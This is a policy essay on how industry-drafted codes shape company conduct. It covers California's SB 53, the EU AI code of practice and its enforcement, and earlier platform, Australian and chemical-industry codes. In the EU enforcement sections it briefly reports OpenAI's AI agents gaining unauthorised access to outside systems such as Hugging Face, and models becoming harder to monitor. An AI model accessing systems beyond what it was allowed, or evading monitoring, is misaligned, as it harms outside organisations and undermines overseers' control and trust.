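California's SB 53, by State Senator Scott Wiener, followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and their 2025 report favoured transparency and checking companies' claims. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, was also a vice-chair for the Code and a co-author of the White House audit. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

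SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how it takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so the Frontier Model Forum's guidance could become part of how they comply. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover a company that wrote "less than two" when it meant 1.97.

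The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the EU's 3% limit comes to $300 million.

SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, and the penalties for breaking a promise give them a reason to promise less. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping a pledge to pause. Anthropic has published a separate framework for complying with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which makes its most ambitious promises somewhat harder for the attorney general to enforce.

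Vague drafting also helps the company here. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied, because the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. Since OpenAI had written the clause, it could explain what it had meant, rather than having to defend its reading of a regulator's text.

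Elected politicians wrote New York's RAISE Act throughout, but the text still moved a long way towards what the industry wanted. The stronger version that the legislature passed in June 2025, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

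The amended act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so removing either state's law would take a court ruling, an act of Congress or a repeal by the state itself.

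## The EU code in use since 2025

Providers have been able to sign the Code since summer 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since 2 August 2026. In late November 2026 the Commission was still collecting information from developers, so there is more evidence about who signed and what officials asked than about whether companies now build or test their models differently.

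### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the best known. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

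The safety chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, so it affects fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, promised to manage systemic risk, but this requires nothing of it unless it develops a model that poses such a risk.

Most of the large American developers signed, including Google, which had expressed doubts during the drafting. In the signing game, this means they expected to lose more by staying out than by following the final text. They may have taken direct enforcement seriously, or the drafters may have made the text mild enough to sign, and we can't tell which from the list of signatories. xAI's choice is more informative because it suggests that at least one developer found safety the easier part to sign. This fits the insider's view that companies fought harder over copyright.

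There is little sign that the code attracted companies with poor records, which theory also suggested a code with weak checks might do. The three developers with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are all covered by a full signature. The companies with lower grades included xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But companies that already did more had less to change, so the pattern is weak evidence of how signing affected them.

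### What signatories have published

Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but the drafters cut most of the duty to publish them, so outsiders can't easily find out whether the safety chapter works.

Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had publicly outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. This is the company's own description, and it had good reason to look compliant at the time.

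It is also hard to tell what OpenAI changed. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) lists what OpenAI presented as the basis of its governance: testing before release, "system cards" that describe each model, a network of outside testers, and a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had all four before the Commission published the Code, and a company can truthfully report that its practices match a code without having changed any of them.

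The Code could still be useful if it stopped companies from abandoning good practices later. The early evidence is discouraging. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had already signed the Code, dropped its pledge to halt training. Signing did not prevent this, because the Code lets each company define its own tiers of acceptable risk.

A comparison with companies that didn't sign would be more informative, but nobody seems to have made one. It would have to allow for California's law, because if Meta and OpenAI both publish safety frameworks, the reason may be that law and not the Code. A better test would compare signatories and non-signatories, before and after the summer of 2025, on something that the Code requires and California doesn't, such as outside evaluation of each systemic risk.

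### The first information requests

The AI Office can now demand documents and information from providers, evaluate their models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to 高, the Commission also opened three channels for outside information: a complaints tool for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool doesn't replace the firm promise of non-retaliation that the drafters removed from the Code.

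The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

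In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects every provider either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, a company that didn't sign must comply with the Act but can ignore the chapters. But if officials use the chapters as their checklist for everyone, the drafters' wording also affects Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. She said the Commission had left some providers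 out because it had already been in close dialogue with them, so a request is not a sign that a company behaved worse than others.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The copyright chapter has 21 signatories. If the list of signatories was much the same in August, when the Commission sent its questions, at least ten of the companies it asked had not signed, but the rest may all have signed.

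The safety questions relate to clauses that companies contested during drafting. The table compares what a signatory promised with what the Act alone requires.

| Question | Signatory | Company that did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model? | Outsiders as well, unless the model is similarly safe to an older one or no qualified evaluator is available | The Act requires an evaluation but does not specify who carries it out |
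| How secure must the model be? | Secure enough to meet a goal that the company defines, covering at least non-state attackers and insiders | Adequately protected |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Without undue delay |

The code's wording should matter most for external evaluation. If a signatory tested its newest model only in-house, the AI Office can ask which exemption it relied on and check whether it met the conditions. Meta, which did not sign the code, could instead argue that its own tests were enough, and the Office would have to show why they weren't. The wording matters less for security, because the drafters let each company set its own goal.

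According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and the company risks a fine only after the second.

### Later enforcement

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents in which the companies' AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had first reviewed the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so they may be the August requests rather than a second round.

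In November, the Commission asked both companies new questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the companies answer fully, the Commission will know much more than the public about whether the Code has changed anything.

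*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics think enforcement is too slow and lacks resources. In an open letter, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. For example, the Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model. If a developer reports slightly less, a regulator that can't check the figure has little reason to ask about systemic risk.

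The Commission is at least preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. If an infringement ended in January 2027, the Commission would normally have until January 2032 to impose a fine, but taking one of these steps in December 2031 could give it almost five more years. Companies under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

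### A test of incident reporting

In July 2026 two OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from "a company blog post". But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

Both accounts could be right if the notification came after the blog post, but neither settles whether OpenAI kept its promise. That depends on whether OpenAI reported the incident within five days of learning of it, which is the Code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity incident.

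OpenAI may not have had to report the incident, as the title of Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) suggests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. If no report was required, OpenAI went beyond the law weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. That would be mild evidence that the reporting rules affect conduct, although a company has little to lose by reporting something that is about to become public.

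The doubt comes from the Act's definitions, which exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market, according to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). A developer could argue that a model still in internal testing has no legal provider, so no reporting duty applies. The commentary describes this as a structural gap, since a dangerous model can cause harm before its release. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents behind the information requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

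Better drafting could not have closed this gap. The Code's writers could ask signatories to report incidents during testing, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act or obstructing its enforcement.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a second incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

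The Code's stricter deadlines, which some outsiders praised, address only the easier half of this problem. A deadline starts only once an incident counts as serious, and the company makes that judgement first. If it decides that an intrusion was minor, no deadline applies.

These incidents don't help much in comparing signatories with other companies. The Chinese commentary also mentions an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model, so both signatories and non-signatories had trouble during testing that summer.

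### Writing that continues after adoption

The Code's text has not changed since July 2025, but several bodies are still working out what it means. The Commission has issued guidelines on key concepts for general-purpose models. Without any change to the Code, such definitions can decide, for example, whether a company that retrains someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.

Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. This is a much narrower group than the thousand people who could comment on the drafts. Suppose several companies ask the taskforce how hard they must look before declaring that no qualified outside evaluator exists. If the taskforce answers that three emails are enough, it weakens the duty without a public draft or a round of comments. As chair, the AI Office could equally insist on a strict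 reading.

A seat on the taskforce is also a reason to sign. In the signing game, it raises k, what a company loses by staying out, because a company that refuses to sign has less say over how officials interpret a text they may apply to it anyway.

Civil society has a place elsewhere, on the Act's Advisory Forum. The Forum met in November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. The AI Office updated the Forum's members on enforcement, which is different from discussing with them how a particular clause applies.

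The clearest example of the code still being written is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October. It interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture.

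The report interprets these measures as a lawyer would a statute, from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also applies two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities for each measure and draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

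The method used to interpret a text can change what a company has to do, and can recover some of the precision lost in drafting. For example, a developer might make one employee responsible for assurance and have that employee report to the head of product. This allocates the responsibility on a literal reading, but on a reading based on purpose, the employee would also need enough independence to tell the head of product that a release is unsafe. The report can't bind companies, but a checklist makes it easier for the AI Office to ask why a company did something else.

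The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and covers the other two measures in less depth. It therefore adds less detail on the weakened whistleblower provision, which is part of Measure 8.3.

### The energy-reporting case

A dispute over energy data tested whether anyone can correct a clause of the Code after its adoption. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing resources they used. The Code, however, contains an exemption for missing energy data.

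In July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, called this a loophole and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission approved the Code days later with the exemption still in it. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violated the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

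The legal argument is strong, because the Act already accepts an estimate when measurements are missing. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and has no electricity meter. If each chip draws about one kilowatt, training used roughly 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Cooling might add 30%, bringing the total to about 28 gigawatt-hours. This estimate is rough but far more useful than a blank entry. The exemption is easier to defend if a provider doesn't know what hardware its cloud supplier used.

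The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code general validity through an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had suggested. Legislators abolished that power in July, which made the question irrelevant.

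Anjinho closed the inquiry in October. The European Ombudsman's notice, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), does not oblige the Commission to do anything and leaves the exemption in place.

The Commission may address the problem another way. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study for the Commission on how to measure energy use during training and everyday operation. The study could lead to a measurement framework and an energy label. A common method would weaken providers' excuse that they can't calculate their energy use.

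Until then, a signatory that leaves the figure blank may be following the Code while breaking the Act. The Code gives signatories no presumption of conformity, so the Commission could still take action, but it would be acting against a company for relying on a text the Commission itself had assessed as adequate.

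## Evaluations of earlier codes for online platforms

The Code is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on companies, but social media companies have worked under similar codes since 2016. Two European codes began as voluntary promises and later gained a role under EU law. In Australia, industry associations draft codes that bind whole sectors, and a regulator can refuse a draft and write the rules itself.

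### The hate speech code

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. Two digital rights groups, European Digital Rights and Access Now, left the Commission's wider talks with the industry in protest, saying the negotiators had shut out civil society. The companies' main promise was to review the majority of valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary.

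To measure compliance, the Commission relied on charities and a few public bodies, which spent about six weeks reporting posts they considered illegal and recording what each company did. In the seventh round, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). The first-round figures below come from Agence Europe and the others from the Commission.

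| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Mid-2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The code may not explain all of the large early improvement. Review speed rose most during 2017, the year Germany passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts. The companies may have hired more reviewers because of the code, the German law, or the risk that the EU would pass a similar law.

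The share of notices reviewed in time then fell by 26 points in two years, to 64%. No company broke the code, because it required only a majority. The code's drafters had set a target that the companies as a group passed by the second round, and nothing in the code obliged them to keep up their best performance.

The averages also hide differences between users. Some organisations could report content through special channels for "trusted flaggers", and in 2022 the companies' removal rate for these reports was 25 percentage points higher than for reports from ordinary users. Given the number of notices sent through each channel, this implies removal rates of roughly 83% for trusted flaggers and 58% for ordinary users.

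The overall removal rate also depends on how the notices were divided among platforms. Facebook received 1,558 notices and removed 69% of the posts, while Twitter received 1,097 and removed 45%. If the testers had sent 1,097 notices to Facebook and 1,558 to Twitter, the overall rate would have been three percentage points lower with no change in either company's conduct.

A company could reach a 100% removal rate by deleting every reported post, so a higher rate isn't always better. Facebook disagreed with the testers on 15.5% of the notices it received, and YouTube on 3%. The tests covered only reported posts, so they can't show how much hate speech users saw. Companies may also have tried harder during the test weeks. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020) mentions that comparable evaluations at other times gave different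 results.

In January 2025, at the signatories' request, the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed a revised version under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Seven of the twelve signatories are large enough that they must now have their compliance independently audited each year. But the target is still to review at least 50% of notices within 24 hours, a much smaller share than companies reviewed in that time in 2020.

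The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that the platforms that received notices met the target in the first test, in late 2025. All of them except X, formerly Twitter, disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because testers had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission considers the results impossible to compare with earlier rounds because the test method changed so much, so nobody can use them to tell whether legal backing improved compliance.

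### The disinformation code

The disinformation code is a better test of wider drafting, because its authors changed between versions. Platforms and advertising bodies wrote the first version in 2018 at the Commission's request. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020) lists Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla among the signatories. They made 15 commitments on subjects such as labelling political advertisements, closing fake accounts and cutting off advertising income from sites that spread disinformation. A panel of media, academic, fact-checking and civil society representatives objected that the text had no measurable objectives, so nobody could monitor it.

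The panel was largely right. Companies reported on their own work, and outsiders had trouble checking the reports. Colliver examined the code's operation during the 2019 European elections and found progress on specific risks. The Commission also asked ERGA, the group of European audiovisual regulators, to monitor the commitments (Honoré, 2020, *ERGA report on disinformation*). The regulators wanted much more detailed country-level figures than the platforms had provided.

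European Commission staff reached similar conclusions in the *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020). They found that platforms had applied the code unevenly across services and countries, that key terms had no shared definition, and that the commitments left gaps. In *Disinformation* (2020), a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission attributed the shortcomings "mainly" to the code's self-regulatory nature but still called the code a very valuable instrument. The *Study for the assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), prepared separately for the Commission, recommended keeping the code and strengthening its monitoring.

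The Commission published guidance for a stronger version in 2021, and 34 organisations signed the new text in June 2022. This time, fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups helped draft the code, and a law professor, Oreste Pollicino, mediated independently between them and the companies. The new code had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, with indicators that large platforms had to report for each member state.

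| Version | Authors | Content | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Platforms and advertising bodies | 15 commitments, with few measurable targets | Company reports, which regulators and researchers tried to verify |
| 2022 | Platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups | 44 commitments and 128 measures | Regular company reports with indicators for each country |
| 2025 | Essentially the 2022 text | The same list, but some platforms had dropped commitments | The same reports, plus yearly independent audits of the largest platforms |

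Including more participants in the drafting coincided with a better text. Under the new text, a regulator could ask a platform how many fake accounts it had removed in Slovakia, whereas in 2018 the platform could answer with a worldwide total or a description of its policy. But the Commission's guidance and the approaching DSA also encouraged these improvements, so they can't all be attributed to the new drafters.

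There is much less evidence that compliance improved. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, checked large platforms' reports for the first half of 2024 and found that companies often described a tool or policy without showing that it had worked. The additional indicators made such gaps easier to see, but this helps a regulator only if it can act on them.

The new participants also couldn't stop a company from leaving the code. X left in May 2023, three months before the DSA's main duties began to apply to it. That September, a first trial of disinformation indicators in Poland, Slovakia and Spain found that disinformation was easier to come across on X than on five other platforms. Measurements from one point in time can't show that leaving the code made X worse, since a company with weaker controls has more reason to leave.

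Companies that stayed could still drop individual commitments. In January 2025, shortly before the Commission endorsed the code under the DSA, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. It planned to withdraw from the fact-checking commitments before they gained legal weight. Fact-checkers had helped write those commitments and had reason to want them strong, but they could not make Google accept them.

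The conversion took effect in July 2025. The code is now a benchmark for judging whether the largest platforms adequately reduce the risks they pose, and auditors check whether each platform complies with the commitments it has retained. This gives companies a reason to promise less, as does California's law on safety frameworks.

X remained subject to the DSA after it left the disinformation code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The code covered both subjects, but the fine was based on duties in the DSA, which applied to X whether or not it was a signatory.

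### Australia's refused code

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, companies can't resign from a code either, because a registered code binds every company in the part of the industry it covers. Industry associations draft the codes for their parts of the industry, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can register a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". After refusing a draft, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead.

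In April 2022, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant asked industry associations to write codes for eight parts of the industry. The codes were to address the most harmful material, including child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda. One was for "designated internet services", a category that includes most websites and apps as well as file storage services such as iCloud and Google Drive.

The first draft, which six associations submitted that November, required only the highest-risk services to look for known child abuse images. It did not require this of storage services, although offenders often use them to share such images. eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023) asked the associations to close this gap. The regulator pointed out that suitable tools were already widely used. Hash-matching tools, for example, compare a digital fingerprint of each file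 with the fingerprints of images that experts have verified as abuse. More than 200 organisations used one such tool.

According to the letter, the associations' draft fell short of voluntary principles on child abuse material that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Dropbox had all endorsed. The industry was therefore offering less in a code backed by penalties than these companies had already promised without them.

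eSafety also objected to how the draft dealt with companies' own rules. It required services to have systems for handling breaches but did not explicitly require them to enforce their policies. A company could have complied by publishing a ban on abuse material and never acting on it.

The associations made what Inman Grant called "significant amendments" and resubmitted the draft in March 2023. They still rejected scanning by storage services, citing privacy and differences between services. According to InnovationAus' *Industry makes last attempt at online safety codes*, the revised code also added a limit based on whether a provider could review or remove material. A storage service that considered itself unable to review files did not have to enforce its own rules against abuse material.

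eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) explains why the regulator refused the code that May. One concern was that services would judge their capability by their existing design and would have no reason to change it. The regulator also refused a code for messaging, gaming and dating services, accepted five others, and sent the search engine code back because it did not deal with generative AI. A revised search code later passed, so six of the eight survived.

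eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) replaced the refused code.

| Subject | Industry's final draft, March 2023 | Binding standard, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images in file storage | No duty to look for them | Detect and remove them, with exceptions for feasibility and encryption |
| Investment in finding new abuse material | Highest-risk services only | Also storage services with at least 500,000 monthly users in Australia |
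| Enforcing a service's own rules | Not required of storage services that consider themselves unable to review files | Required "in an appropriate way", and a company taken to court must produce evidence of what it did |
| AI services that can generate the most harmful material | No category of their own | Prevent abusive output, regularly test models and correct problems |
| Sites that host AI models | No category of their own | Require uploaders to reduce the risk that their models produce abuse material |

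The standard is stricter than the refused draft about what companies must do, and it makes a breach easier to show. The regulator can also require a company to report why it thought detection was not feasible and what it did instead. Under the draft, a storage service could have decided for itself whether detection was feasible.

But the regulator softened its text too. It published draft standards in November 2023 and received 51 written submissions. One of these, from DIGI (2024), made 48 recommendations. DIGI had co-led the drafting of the original codes, and its founding members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. DIGI wanted the regulator to consider whether reviewing or removing material was practical, and the final standard excuses companies from detection that is not "reasonably practicable". DIGI also wanted protection for encryption, and the final text does not require companies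 to weaken it. Civil society groups, including Access Now, had asked for that as well, so the change wasn't simply a concession to industry.

The standard does not include everything DIGI proposed. DIGI wanted only services with more than two million Australian users to have to look for known terrorist material, but the standard has no such threshold. eSafety also did not adopt DIGI's proposed exemption for monitoring private communications. The standard's exemption for information security is narrower than the one in the industry's first draft, which excused anything that made "other information security measures less effective" and could have covered almost any change to a service.

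Some of the industry's wording remained in the standard after the refusal. The March 2023 draft warned that "not all providers will always have sufficient visibility" of content, and a note in the standard repeats this almost word for word about companies that run generative AI services. Under the standard, however, a company without full control of its model must still use whatever other safeguards are available.

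Because the regulator refused the code, storage services had no binding duty under either the code or the standard to look for known abuse images until December 2024, when the standard came into force. The codes that the regulator had accepted in mid-2023 took effect about a year earlier.

The threat of refusal may have been more effective for the second set of codes. In 2025 the associations submitted codes on pornography and other material unsuitable for children. eSafety registered three and sought more safety commitments on the rest, which it had registered by September, according to the industry statement *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025). The associations had already seen eSafety replace two of their earlier codes. But the second set covered a different subject, so its drafts may also have been easier to accept.

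### What companies did under the Australian rules

The clearest effects on AI companies came from clauses that were missing from the industry's draft. In September 2025 the regulator, eSafety, warned a company that ran three "nudify" services, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. *Formal warning* (2025) found that the company had no effective means of preventing or detecting child abuse material in the services' output. The company then withdrew the services from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month.

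eSafety also reported that Hugging Face changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Everyone who uploads a model now has to take steps to stop people using it to make child abuse or terrorist material. The standard requires almost exactly this, with possible penalties of up to A$49.5 million for companies that fail to comply. It is unusually direct evidence of a rule's wording changing what an AI company does, although what changed was a contract, and its effect depends on whether Hugging Face enforces it.

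The three services that withdrew had relaunched under a new owner by May 2026, as eSafety noted when it acted against another nudify provider. The regulator hasn't published figures on whether fewer pupils became victims, and some users may have moved to other services.

Industry-written codes can be enforced too. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists seven actions between August 2025 and November 2026. Four, including a court case against Telegram and an undertaking from Roblox, concern the standards that the regulator wrote. The other three concern the second set of codes, which industry wrote. A registered code is enforceable whoever drafted it, so who writes a code matters mainly because it affects what the code requires.

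### Applying this to AI safety duties

A few AI safety duties could have tests like those for hate speech. An outside group could send a model 1,000 disguised requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it answers. The results would have the same weaknesses as the hate speech figures. They would depend on which requests the testers chose, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

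The worst harms are too rare to count this way. Suppose that serious AI accidents happen on average once every two years, and that an effective code would halve that rate. The chance of three years without an accident would be 22% if the code did nothing and 47% if it worked, so three such years would be weak evidence that the code worked.

Regulators can count activities, such as how many models outsiders tested before release. But a company can review a hate speech notice within 24 hours and still make the wrong decision, or complete an AI evaluation on time and still miss the danger. Activity counts are most useful when someone has already shown that the activity reduces the harm, which nobody has done for many AI evaluations.

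Evidence about the texts of codes applies better to AI. Readers could see that the Australian draft left out storage services without knowing how many abuse images those services held. They can likewise see whether an AI code lacks a duty to use outside evaluators.

A regulator would find it harder to refuse such a code, however. When the Australian associations objected to scanning stored files, the regulator could point to tools that large companies already used. If AI developers say that there are too few qualified evaluators, or that a security measure would stop their researchers from working, the regulator may have no comparable example to cite in response.

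## Before-and-after studies of codes in other industries

Researchers can measure a code's effects much better in the chemical industry than in AI. Since 1987, American chemical plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners have joined the industry's own code. This lets researchers compare members with non-members over many years. Nuclear power companies and European carmakers also helped write their own rules, but almost all of them took part, so there are too few outsiders to compare them with.

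### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 to improve its members' safety and public image. Every member had to adopt it.

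The code contained more than 100 management practices but left each firm to set its own pollution targets. Firms assessed their own progress once a year. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry. Members were dirtier than similar firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly.

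When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that the code did harm.

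The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the code would have looked like a success if members had not been compared with non-members. After 1990, however, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the code drew public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the code helped by prompting non-members to improve, but the comparison counts that improvement against it.

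### Handling selection

Firms choose whether to join, and their reasons may also affect how much they pollute. If firms that struggle to clean up join to get advice, members will look bad even if the code helps them. A code that does nothing will look effective if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity.

Most of the dirtier membership predates the code, which is evidence against adverse selection. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger count 126 member firms in 1988, before Responsible Care began, and 142 in 2001 (*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*). Most members had joined a trade association that later adopted a code, so they can't have joined to hide behind it, although they could have left.

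Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove the effect of selection with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Changes at plants like the one in Louisiana can then be used to estimate how membership affects pollution.

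The method fails if Dow's engineers develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and also use it in Louisiana, because the Louisiana plant would then improve for reasons unrelated to the code. The resulting error would usually make the code look better than it is, so it can't easily explain why the study found no benefit.

In the working paper, membership had no statistically significant effect on air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% cut to a 12% increase. The version the two economists published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The gap between the two versions is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but neither found that the code reduced pollution on average.

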